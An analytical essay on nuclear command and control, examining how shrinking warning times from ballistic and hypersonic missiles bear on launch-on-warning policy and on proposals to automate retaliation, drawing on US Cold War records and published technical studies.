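# Shrinking decision time and the pressure to automate nuclear retaliation

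## How a nuclear attack is detected, decided on and answered

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is credible only if the retaliation would really come. Besides warheads and missiles, a state needs sensors to detect an attack, people with the authority to answer it, procedures for them to follow, and links to carry their orders to the forces. Strategists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In the United States, the president alone would decide what to do after being told that missiles were on the way.

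Some strategists doubt that people can keep carrying out nuclear retaliation themselves. New missiles may leave less time between warning and impact, and attacks on satellites, computer networks or leaders could prevent an order from being given or delivered. Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep retaliation under human control. Whether these pressures give nuclear-armed states good reason to automate it depends largely on which tasks a machine would take over, and so on who does those tasks now.

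### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

The American system is the best documented. If a missile left a silo in Russia, American infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight, when the engines are burning. Ground radars would then track it through the middle of its course. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists radar sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, the United Kingdom and Greenland.

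The radars also serve as a check on the satellites. American procedure is to seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor, a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". A single fault should not yield a confirmed attack, because a heat source that triggers a false infrared detection returns no radar echo, and a faulty radar produces no heat. The rule adds delay, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until the missile has climbed above the radar's horizon.

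What happens to the sensor data is partly automatic and partly not. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides the process into four steps:

- Surveillance: the sensors detect an event and report it.
- Correlation: analysts and computers combine the reports with one another and with intelligence.
- Warning: automated displays show the event, and staff confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid.
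- Assessment: for an attack on North America, the commander of the joint American and Canadian air defence command, NORAD, judges how likely it is that the attack is real.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, accordingly calls the present warning systems semi-automated: machines detect and track, and human operators interpret.

The assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. The president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed that authority in 2024. According to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, a military aide keeps a satchel near the president that reportedly holds a book of prepared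 war plans. The president can pick one of these plans, wait, or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, to draw up another.

If the president chooses to strike, the remaining steps are quick and almost mechanical. According to a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, officers in the Pentagon's war room challenge the president to prove his identity with secret codes. They then format the order and send it directly to submarines, missile crews and bombers. The message is about half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen option, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and further codes that prove the order is genuine. The crews check those last codes against codes they hold, then launch.

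Launch on warning means retaliating before the attacking missiles land. To do this, the United States would have to complete all of this within the missiles' flight time, which is at most about half an hour. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said that the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

Machines already detect possible attacks and sort, display and transmit the data, but they do not decide whether a warning is credible or whether it should lead to nuclear war.

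### Second strike

A president who distrusts a warning can ride out the attack, which means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. Waiting is a realistic option only if enough forces would survive to retaliate. Retaliation by those surviving forces is called a second strike, and most accounts of stable deterrence rest on the ability to deliver one.

If one state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, the rival could not carry out its threat to retaliate. In a crisis, the stronger state would be tempted to strike, and the weaker one, knowing this, would be tempted to fire first or at the earliest sign of attack. But if enough of the rival's weapons would survive to do unbearable damage, the stronger state would no longer benefit from striking first, and the rival would not have to hurry. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), a former missile launch officer,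 therefore recommended removing launch on warning from the president's options and concentrating on a command system sturdy enough for a second strike.

Retaliation requires a way to send orders as well as weapons that survive. American submarines at sea may well outlast an attack, and bombers can leave their bases in time, but a submarine that receives no order will not retaliate. The United States therefore keeps backups for its fixed command centres. The Department of Defense keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes. Another aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles if the control centres on the ground are destroyed. During the Cold War, the United States also had a missile that carried a transmitter instead of a warhead and would have broadcast launch codes to the forces from above. All of these systems depend on a person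 to give the order.

The links might fail in a nuclear attack. The Department of Defense expects nuclear explosions to disrupt some of them for minutes or hours, and Cortino and Murphy report that experts often question whether even the specially protected ones would survive. An attacker might therefore attempt a decapitation strike, which targets the leaders or the links and leaves most of the weapons alone. Fear of such a strike and shortage of time are the two main motives for automation.

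Deterrence requires both the means to retaliate and a convincing willingness to use them, as Larsen writes in his account of the American system. Survivable forces provide the means, but a leader whose country is already in ruins might see no point in ruining another. Some arguments for automated launch start from that doubt.

### "Always" and "never"

NC3 has to meet two competing demands, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out. A weapon must work every time the president authorises its use, and it must not go off in any other circumstances or through any other cause. Practitioners shorten this to "always/never".

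Both the "always" and "never" requirements are expressed as probabilities. For "always", the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a Strategic Command instruction on testing command procedures. The measure is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every action needed to commit a weapon. For "never", the Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million for each serious accident.

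These demanding standards cover weapons that go off without the proper signals and crews that fail to act on a proper order. They do not cover a proper order that a president gives because of a false alarm, since a missile launched on that order has worked as designed. The most important risk for automated retaliation lies in the decision and the evidence behind it, which engineering limits on the warhead cannot address.

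Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains why nuclear weapons cannot be made both as ready and as safe as possible. Weapons that are always ready to fire, or that a machine can trigger, are more likely to go off by mistake. Weapons that are heavily safeguarded and cut off from the command network are more likely to be lost or useless in a crisis. He illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which both governments try to make retaliation certain. The Soviet side builds a doomsday device that responds automatically to attack, the American side leaves too much authority with an unbalanced wing commander, and the combination destroys the world.

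### Five levels of delegation

"Automation" covers a wide range of choices for a state. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington, rates better communications and decision support as relatively low in risk and says states should avoid automated retaliatory launch. Several arrangements lie in between. The scale below orders them by how much a person still decides once an attack seems to have begun.

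| Level | What people settle in advance | What a person still decides at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines inform, people decide | Plans and procedures | Whether the attack is real, whether to retaliate, how and when |
| 2. Predelegation to human officers | Who may launch, and under what conditions | An officer judges whether the conditions hold and whether to launch |
| 3. Pre-selected responses | Which retaliation fits which type of attack | Whether the attack is real and fits the description, and whether to trigger the response |
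| 4. Automated launch after detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | Targets, conditions, and when to switch the system on | Nothing, unless someone can still switch it off |
| 5. Automated launch on warning alone | Targets, conditions, and when to switch the system on | Nothing, unless someone can still switch it off |

The American procedure described above belongs at level 1. Predelegation, at level 2, predates nuclear missiles. Knight-Boyle reproduces the directive of July 1945 that told General Carl Spaatz to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. The directive ordered an attack rather than retaliation, but it shows what delegation means in practice, since Spaatz needed no further approval from Washington. In August, Truman took control of any further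 use of the bomb.

The president's satchel contains prepared plans from which the president can choose. With a pre-selected response, at level 3, the leader has already chosen a plan for each type of attack that planners can describe, and only has to confirm and trigger it. This reduces the time needed for deliberation, but not the time needed to check whether the warning is true.

The large step comes between levels 3 and 4, because only levels 4 and 5 meet Cortino and Murphy's definition of autonomous command and control as a system that will execute operations without human input. A level 4 system acts only after it detects explosions on the state's own territory and receives no communication from the state's leaders. The Soviet Union's Perimeter, the best-known "dead hand", is at or near this level. A level 5 system acts on a forecast of an attack, when the missiles have not yet landed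 and may not exist.

Even at levels 4 and 5, someone decides to switch the system on, but this is a poor substitute for deciding to retaliate. A leader who activates a dead hand during a crisis does not know whether an attack will come. He must judge whether the sensors and software will be right about every event that follows, including events nobody has thought of. If he can also switch the system off, he keeps some control, but he loses it if he is killed or cut off, which is the situation the system was built for.

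Automating launch would also require hardware changes. In modern American warheads, one of the two electrical locks opens only on a signal of human intent. The Department of Defense specifies that a human must enter this signal and that the weapon may not store it. For automated launch, a machine would have to enter the signal instead.

### Fixed rules and learned ones

The scale deliberately leaves out artificial intelligence because any of its five levels could use either of two quite different kinds of software.

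In a rule-based system, engineers write down the conditions in full. For example, the program might transmit the launch order if detonation sensors at several sites report an explosion and no message from the leadership arrives within a set time. An inspector can read the rule and argue about it. A machine-learning system works out its own criteria from examples. Agahi gives the case of software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Nobody writes out the full test, and it may be hard to say afterwards why the program judged as it did. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, worries in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* about this opacity and about emergent behaviour, meaning unprogrammed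 results that arise when several such models interact.

A state could therefore build a level 5 system from fixed rules and old computers. It could also use machine learning throughout a level 1 system and leave the president's authority formally unchanged, although what the president saw would then depend on the models. Current American modernisation looks nothing like that level 5 system. Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most of the upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital, and that machine learning is likely to be used in planning, intelligence and early warning.

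A command system can behave unpredictably even when its rules are readable. In Lindsay's reading of *Dr. Strangelove*, the fixed routines and failsafe procedures meant to make the command systems dependable made them less so, and no character fully understood how the whole would behave. Systems that learn from data add another difficulty, because they need examples. Dumbacher calls good training data for early warning a notable challenge. Many missile tests have been recorded, but no state has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack.

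## How many minutes a leader has, and why launch on warning sets the limit

Of the half hour or so that a missile from Russia would be in flight, the president would have only what the sensors, the staff and the launch crews left him:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening) − (transmission + launch)

Convening time covers getting the president and his advisers onto the emergency line and explaining what the sensors show. Launch time includes the missiles' climb to a safe distance from explosions over their bases. The formula applies only to launch on warning.

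### Putting numbers in

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) gives flight times of about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and about 15 for a missile launched from a submarine. Lowther and McGiffin are American deterrence specialists who think the United States may need an automated response. In a 1975 study, analysts at the RAND research institute estimated that Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The study is described by the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that obtains and publishes government records.

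Thirty minutes minus seven leaves 23 for everything that comes earlier. This roughly matches the estimate of James Martin, a naval officer who told a government advisory committee in the early 1970s that the president would have "about 20 minutes in there" to decide on launch on warning. The other three minutes would allow time for satellites to detect the launches and for the first report to reach a command post.

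Most published estimates are much lower. Lowther and McGiffin write that a president may have "at most, six minutes". Their follow-up five years later, War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, quotes an estimate of less than ten minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, put the time at three to seven minutes, according to Robert Gates's memoirs, quoted in Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012).

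Radar probably explains much of the gap between 20 minutes and six. Satellites gave nearly 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet intercontinental attack, but the early-warning radars of the 1960s gave only about 15. Dual phenomenology requires radar to confirm what the satellites have detected, so a president who waits for confirmation loses up to half the flight time. Subtracting seven minutes from the remaining 15 leaves eight, and two or three minutes of assessment and briefing reduce that to five or six. This is a reconstruction, because Lowther and McGiffin do not show how they reached their figure, and newer radars may leave the president somewhat more time.

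A missile from a submarine gives the same result by a shorter route. Its 15 minutes of flight, less seven for the launch, leave eight for detection, assessment, convening and decision together. "At most six" is a reasonable estimate here even if the radars pick up the missile quickly. (Lowther and McGiffin's article also contains a quite different six minutes, the whole flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile, and the two are easy to mix up.)

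A submarine close to the coast could leave even less time. In 1981, Pentagon analysts assumed 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the sea's surface and the first attacks on American command and communications sites. They concluded that no combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order that quickly. The silos might have survived longer, but this would not have helped if no order could reach them. The time available therefore depends on the shortest missile flight to any site needed to give or send the order, which may be a command post or a transmitter.

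Leaders of neighbouring states have even less time. Islamabad and New Delhi are roughly 700 kilometres apart. At such ranges the curvature of the Earth matters little, and a projectile on the most efficient path stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity. That comes to a little over six minutes, and the engine burn adds perhaps another minute. A missile on a flatter path would arrive sooner.

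| Attack | Minutes available | Minutes to send the order and launch | Left for all earlier steps and the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, counting from satellite warning | about 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Intercontinental missile, counting from radar warning | about 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Submarine-launched missile | about 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Missile between Islamabad and New Delhi, with the American launch time | 6 to 7 | 7 | none |

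India and Pakistan have different missiles and procedures, so the American figure of seven minutes may not apply to them. But even if their crews could fire within three minutes, as American intelligence in the late 1970s believed much of the Soviet force could, only three or four minutes would remain for detection, assessment, convening leaders and the decision. A government with so little time cannot both deliberate and launch on warning. It can either wait for the warheads to land or decide its response in advance.

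### Which minutes a machine could save

Machines could save time in assessment, which is partly calculation and partly people talking, but a faster computer would not lengthen a missile's flight or let a ground radar detect missiles beyond the horizon. In the War on the Rocks follow-up, Lowther and McGiffin suggest having several differently designed algorithms examine each infrared signal. If their results all matched, the result would go forward. Otherwise, a person would have to review it. Lowther and McGiffin also propose software that would show the president the retaliation plan closest to one he had chosen in peacetime. He would still decide, but he would start from a suggestion.

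Convening decision-makers faster would save relatively little time. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, told him in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the White House switchboard could have connected the president at once during a false alarm that October. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) It takes longer to get someone who has just woken up to understand what the sensors show and how far to trust it.

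Procedure seems to have affected the speed of launch crews more than machinery did. In a 1970s study published by the National Security Archive, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas were surprised to find that crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, on top of four for decoding and transmission higher up. Crews had once needed only six minutes, but the Air Force had lengthened the interval so that none would try to fire before all the others were ready. Blair, who served in a launch crew at about that time, told the Archive that the figure was out of date and that crews of his generation needed three minutes at most. If he was right, the Air Force saved eight minutes by changing a rule, which is more than the whole decision time in most estimates. Little time is left to save at this stage. As early as 1962, the secretary of the Air Force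 told President Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all launch within thirty seconds.

Machines that only inform and transmit would give the president more time to think, because he gains every minute saved in these steps. Automated launch instead cuts the time for the decision itself to zero. A state needs to do this only if the other steps already take up nearly all of the missiles' flight time, as they did in the Pentagon's 3.5-minute case, and if it insists on firing before the warheads land.

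### The deadline is a choice

A president has to hurry only if he would lose something he could have used by waiting, and that depends on the weapon. A missile in a silo cannot move, the enemy knows where it is, and nobody can recall it after launch. A bomber can take off on warning and return if the warning was false. A submarine at sea is hard to find and gains nothing from firing early. The deadline for an irrevocable decision therefore comes mainly from the silos and the command posts and communication links that carry the order.

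If the president is prepared to lose the silo missiles, the flight time no longer limits how long he or she has to decide. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, seems to have taken this view. A general once defended a new warning satellite to him by saying it would make launch on warning possible. According to a witness whose account the National Security Archive repeats, McNamara was furious and answered that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. Yet in 1961 he had assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. He evidently opposed launch on warning even though he thought it was feasible.

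Waiting also gives a leader better evidence of an attack. A government panel remarked in 1970 that without confirmed reports of nuclear explosions on American soil, perhaps no president could be sure that an attack was in progress. In 1975, RAND's analysts asked whether a president should wait for such reports before launching. But explosions can be confirmed only after the first warheads have landed, and by then many of the silos may have been destroyed. Launch on warning therefore requires a leader to act on weaker evidence, before any explosion can be confirmed.

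A state that rides out an attack before retaliating doesn't need its leaders to decide quickly, but it does need them or their lawful successors to survive. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memorandum of June 1980, wanted a command system that could absorb a very large strike and let the president answer "at a time of our choosing", rather than in the five or ten minutes that NORAD's warning would give him. He doubted that the country's leaders would survive a Soviet strike on the command system as it then was. Pentagon officials had described a similar weakness two years earlier, in a review that Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, sent to the president (*Nuclear Targeting Policy Review*, 1978). They wrote that the reserve forces and their communications might have to last for weeks or months after an attack and lacked the endurance to do so.

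### Why planners wanted the option anyway

McNamara's view did not prevail, mainly because Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate. In the late 1960s, American officials began to worry about the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile. If the Soviet Union fitted it with several warheads that could each strike a different target, fairly few of these missiles might destroy most of the Minuteman silos. The National Security Archive recounts that the Defense Department expected this threat by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence agencies expected it later.

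In 1970 Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, saw three ways for the United States to deal with vulnerable missile silos: acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and put everything to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis, but conceded that Washington might have no alternative. The McDonnell Douglas analysts saw an obvious advantage in it, because Soviet missiles would hit empty silos and their accuracy would no longer matter.

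Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also worried that Soviet submarines might repeatedly explode warheads high above the missile fields, so that no American missile could fly out through the blasts. The planners called this a "pindown" attack. In 1968 they judged that launching on warning was the best military response. They also considered it politically unacceptable, but hoped the objections would fade.

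American war plans gave the Minuteman force hundreds of "time-urgent" targets, chiefly Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which were worth destroying only before their weapons had left. These targets were another reason to launch quickly, even if every American silo would survive an attack.

A subtler argument for launch on warning was that the mere possibility of it could deter an attack. Soviet planners considering a strike on American missile silos could calculate how many missiles they would destroy only if they could count on the Americans to wait. Otherwise, their warheads might hit empty silos while a thousand Minuteman missiles flew toward the Soviet Union. Harold Brown, then a member of the American delegation to the arms talks with Moscow, wrote in the early 1970s that this possibility would make such an attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The doubt is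 enough to have this effect, even if the president never launches on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials therefore wanted to keep Moscow uncertain, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it did no harm "if we appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard".

RAND's analysts accepted the argument and recommended that the United States develop the ability to launch under attack because of its value as a deterrent. But they opposed announcing it as a policy, and they did not think the survival of the land-based missiles was important enough to justify committing the country to such a launch. The Air Force wanted to go further. As a demonstration, it planned to fire a Minuteman from a test base in California in response to a satellite's warning signal, but the deputy secretary of defense cancelled the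 plan.

How much the doubt adds to deterrence depends on what else the attacker has to fear. The Soviet Union could not hope to escape retaliation by American submarines, whatever happened to the silos, so the chance of facing a thousand more missiles made a very bad prospect worse. The argument would be stronger for a country whose silos held most of its force. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, pointed out that the doubt also creates a danger, because in a crisis a side that thinks the other may fire at the first signal has a reason to act before that signal comes.

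### The option enters the war plan

By the late 1970s the United States already had some ability to launch on warning. Blair recalled practising it about a hundred times as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. But the war plan had no separate option for launching only the land-based missiles. Brown's 1978 review asked for one, because launching those missiles at their existing targets would have killed a great many Soviet civilians and probably brought retaliation on American cities. The new targets were supposed to serve a definite purpose and spare the population as far as possible.

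The review warned that launch under attack would not solve the silos' vulnerability, that a president should not face a "use or lose" choice if he had other options, and that relying on launch under attack would raise the risk of accidental war. Brown told Carter that he still intended to develop the option because the missiles would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and remain so for years. A related Pentagon study from that summer, now in the National Security Archive's records, described a constitutional problem. If communications with the president failed, the authority to launch would have to pass within minutes to a successor who was alive, reachable and thoroughly familiar with the warning systems. The analysts wrote that the president could decide in a few minutes, but that as a matter of policy "he shouldn't" have to.

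The option took effect in the war plan on 1 October 1979. Two days later, at four in the morning, the Pentagon's command centre called Odom into a conference about a possible missile attack. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the duty officer to call in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered doing so, but left them out because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom said it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He added that Brzezinski and the president could have joined the call instantly, but would have had only uncertain data on which to base a decision.

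On 8 October he sent Brzezinski a one-page memorandum, the White House's *Launch Under Attack* (1979), urging him to have Brown withdraw the option. He gave four reasons:

- The warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the land-based missiles were under attack. More troubling still, the Soviet Union would very probably attack and disable the warning system itself.
- The option aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets. Odom could not see what this would achieve beyond provoking a major Soviet response.
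- If the president ordered one of the large attack plans a few minutes later, the explosions from the first salvo would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind it. Planners call this fratricide.
- If word of the option leaked, it would look like an admission of strategic inferiority, from a government whose professed policy was to control escalation.

The first reason contains two separate problems, sensor errors and the loss of sensors in an attack. Errors can be reduced, and warning had improved considerably by then. In the Nixon years, a White House analyst reported that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and that the new satellites might produce one false alarm a year. The McDonnell Douglas analysts even called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". An incident the following month gave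 them some support. On 9 November, NORAD's displays wrongly showed a mass Soviet attack, and other sensors helped to disprove it. But all of those sensors were working normally in peacetime. Odom was more afraid of a real attack that began by blinding them, and faster processing could not recover data from a satellite or radar that the enemy had destroyed.

The objections about targets and fratricide apply however good the warning is. Better planning could partly answer them, and Brown's review had already asked for more useful targets. But even a president who launched in time might accomplish very little.

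Odom's memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski. In 1980, Carter signed PD-59, a new directive on nuclear strategy that provided for a pre-planned option to launch on warning but did not make launch on warning national policy. The National Security Archive notes that the launch-on-warning provision never leaked to the press.

### From Reagan's directive to current policy

In 1981 Reagan replaced PD-59 with National Security Decision Directive 13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, which put the ambiguity into writing. The directive kept it American policy "not to rely on" launching nuclear forces "in an irrevocable manner" on warning of a Soviet missile attack, but required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond to such a warning. It also required bombers, which could be recalled, to be ready to take off on warning.

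Reagan had declined to rely on launching missiles on warning, but he had not forbidden it, and war planners took full advantage. The launch-under-attack option had begun as an interim measure to cover a few years of vulnerable silos. During the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive, the planners expanded it from Minuteman missiles alone to include bombers and submarine-launched missiles, and made it one of the major attack options.

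Reagan's directive lasted until 1997, when Clinton approved a new one. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Orders Revised Nuclear Weapon Policy* (1997) described it as the first full rewriting of Reagan's. George W. Bush said as a candidate that so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch, and Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither took the missiles off alert.

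The newest official statement is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), from the last months of the Biden administration. According to Newsbomb's summary of a *Washington Times* report, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, was reviewing the guidance in August 2026 to give the president more options for using short-range nuclear weapons in a regional war, but official policy on when nuclear weapons may be used had not changed.

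In the 2024 report, the department keeps the ability to launch during a nuclear attack but says the United States does not depend on "a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". The president's guidance also tells the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack. If so, the six-minute limit applies to launching under attack, not to American retaliation as a whole. A shortage of time is then a weak reason for the United States to automate its response, but a stronger one for a state that could not expect enough of its weapons, or its leaders, to survive. The department has nevertheless kept its land-based missiles on day-to-day alert, so a president who received a warning would still have to decide within those few minutes whether to use them or risk losing them.

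## What hypersonic and other hard-to-detect missiles do to warning time

In 2019 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the head of Strategic Command how long a Russian hypersonic glide weapon would take to reach the United States. He answered that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that", or even less, depending on its design and launch point. Halving the flight time would cut the president's decision time by far more than half, because sending the order and launching the missiles would still take about seven minutes.

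Hypersonic weapons are missiles that manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than Mach 5, five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles already fly much faster than that, so the name is a poor guide to warning time. Warning time depends on how long the new weapons take to arrive and which sensors can detect them on the way.

### How a glider flies

A boost-glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile. Once the rocket burns out, a ballistic warhead coasts through space. On the trajectory that needs the least energy to cover an intercontinental distance, it climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth. A missile with more energy than that trajectory needs can instead fly a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter and therefore shorter.

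A glider dives back into the upper atmosphere early, pulls up, and uses lift to stay aloft for the rest of the way. Tracy, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator*, put the loss of speed in this manoeuvre at roughly 10 to 20 percent. Drag then slows the glider continuously. In steady flight,

deceleration = (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

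where g is the acceleration of gravity, v the glider's speed, r its distance from the Earth's centre and L/D its ratio of lift to drag. The bracket is the part of the glider's weight that lift has to carry. At very high speed this is well below the full weight, because the Earth's surface curves away beneath the glider. With an L/D of 2.6, a glider at 6 km per second loses about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km per second it loses twice as much, so a glider brakes harder the slower it gets. It also sinks, from about 43 km at Mach 15 to about 26 km at Mach 5, according to Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1*.

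A hypersonic glider can steer around a region or approach from an unexpected side, whereas a ballistic warhead's path is largely predictable after its rocket burns out. Each turn uses lift that would otherwise hold the glider up, so turning reduces its speed and range.

### Flight times on the same rocket

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) is the most detailed public test of the claim about speed. Tracy was then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and Wright was at MIT. They based their simulated glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle that flew in 2010 and 2011. They gave it a mass of 1,000 kg and a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, which Acton (2015) had estimated from the Pentagon's flight data in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*.

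Tracy and Wright's program computes the glide in small time steps from gravity, lift, drag and the apparent centrifugal force, over a spherical, non-rotating Earth. It uses standard ballistic equations for the boost and the coast through space. The pull-up is hard to simulate with public data, so they used Acton's simpler analytic method for it. At the end of the glide, the vehicle flips upside down so that its lift drives it into a steep dive. To check the model, they ran it with the starting speed and altitude from one of Acton's cases and got a maximum glide of 7,630 km, compared with his 7,500 km.

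Tracy and Wright compare a glider and a ballistic warhead of equal mass, both launched on the three-stage Minotaur IV rocket. The glider begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km per second. Applying the deceleration formula from that point gives total flight times of roughly 19 minutes for 6,000 km, 22 for 7,000 km and 26 for 8,000 km. Their own figure for a flight from western Russia to the eastern United States is 25 minutes.

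A ballistic warhead on the usual high trajectory takes about 25, 27 and 30 minutes to cover the same three distances, according to standard orbital formulas with a small allowance for the boost phase. The glider therefore arrives about five minutes sooner than the missiles American planners have long expected.

However, the glider is slower than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory at every distance Tracy and Wright modelled, from 6,000 to 8,500 km. The gap grows with distance because drag has longer to slow the glider. An attacker who wanted the shortest possible intercontinental flight time would choose the depressed ballistic missile. This requires no new kind of weapon, but the rocket must be powerful enough, because a missile on a flat trajectory travels less far for the same energy.

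These results depend on a single glider design, which fell short of the lift-to-drag ratio of 3.5 to 4 that its builders had hoped for. But according to the formula, a glider with a ratio of 4 and the same start would finish the 8,000 km flight only about a minute sooner.

Fifteen minutes is possible only if the glider is launched much closer to the United States, and a ballistic missile launched from the same place would gain the same advantage. Tracy and Wright accuse the commander of presenting an advantage of forward basing as an advantage of hypersonic technology. That is a fair criticism of his comparison, although he did mention the launch point.

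### Whether satellites would lose the glider

A slower weapon could still shorten the warning if nobody noticed it coming. However, infrared satellites would detect the launch of an intercontinental glider within the first minutes of flight, just as they would an intercontinental ballistic missile, because the rockets that launch them are equally bright. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) is therefore wrong, at least about the launch, to claim that low flight and high speed greatly reduce the chance of timely detection.

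After burnout, a glider is easier for an infrared sensor to follow than a ballistic warhead. A warhead coasting through space is usually colder than 300 kelvin (about room temperature), while friction with the air heats a glider's skin to well over 1,000 kelvin. Tracy and Wright calculated how much infrared light a glider would send upward and compared it with public estimates of what American satellites can detect. The older Defense Support Program satellites need about 20 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of brightness in a given direction. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) needs about 6, if it performs like the notional system that an American Physical Society panel described in 2004. Tracy and Wright concluded that a glider starting at 6 km per second would stay above the older satellites' threshold for 19 minutes, and above the SBIRS threshold for almost the whole glide.

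Two aerospace engineers found serious mistakes in the heat calculation. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, showed that the glider as Tracy and Wright had angled it to the airflow would have an L/D of only 0.4, too little to hold it up. The formula for heating also gave temperatures that were too high. A full simulation of the airflow at 6 km per second produced far less light:

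| Wavelength band | Tracy and Wright | Candler and Leyva | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older satellites | 43 | 3 | 20 |
| SBIRS | 370 | 22 | 6 |

*Brightness from above, in kilowatts per steradian, rounded.*

If Candler and Leyva are right, the older satellites would miss the entire glide, but SBIRS would still detect it with a margin of nearly four to one. Tracy and Wright (2023), in a reply also titled *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, accepted the new aerodynamic data as an improvement. They also noted that an earlier airflow simulation of the same glider, by Niu and colleagues, gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian in conditions where Candler and Leyva's gave about 18. A difference in altitude explains part of this gap, and nobody has explained the rest.

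The dispute matters most near the end of the flight. In their first paper, Tracy and Wright estimated that SBIRS would lose track of the glider only once it had slowed below 1.6 km per second, when it could fly at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side. A dimmer glider would disappear from view sooner, leaving a wider area where its target could be. But by then the president would have known of the launch for about twenty minutes.

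Pentagon officials said in 2020 that gliders are at least twenty times dimmer than the targets SBIRS can track. Tracy and Wright think the officials were comparing gliders with rocket plumes. A glider dimmer than a plume is still detectable if it is brighter than the faintest object the satellite can detect. They also attribute the exaggerated claims to the Pentagon's interest in funding new weapons and satellites. Their flight model cannot establish that motive, but their analysis of whether satellites can detect gliders does not depend on it.

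### What ground radar loses

Radar is another matter. The lower an object flies, the closer it must come before it rises above a ground radar's horizon. For a radar at sea level,

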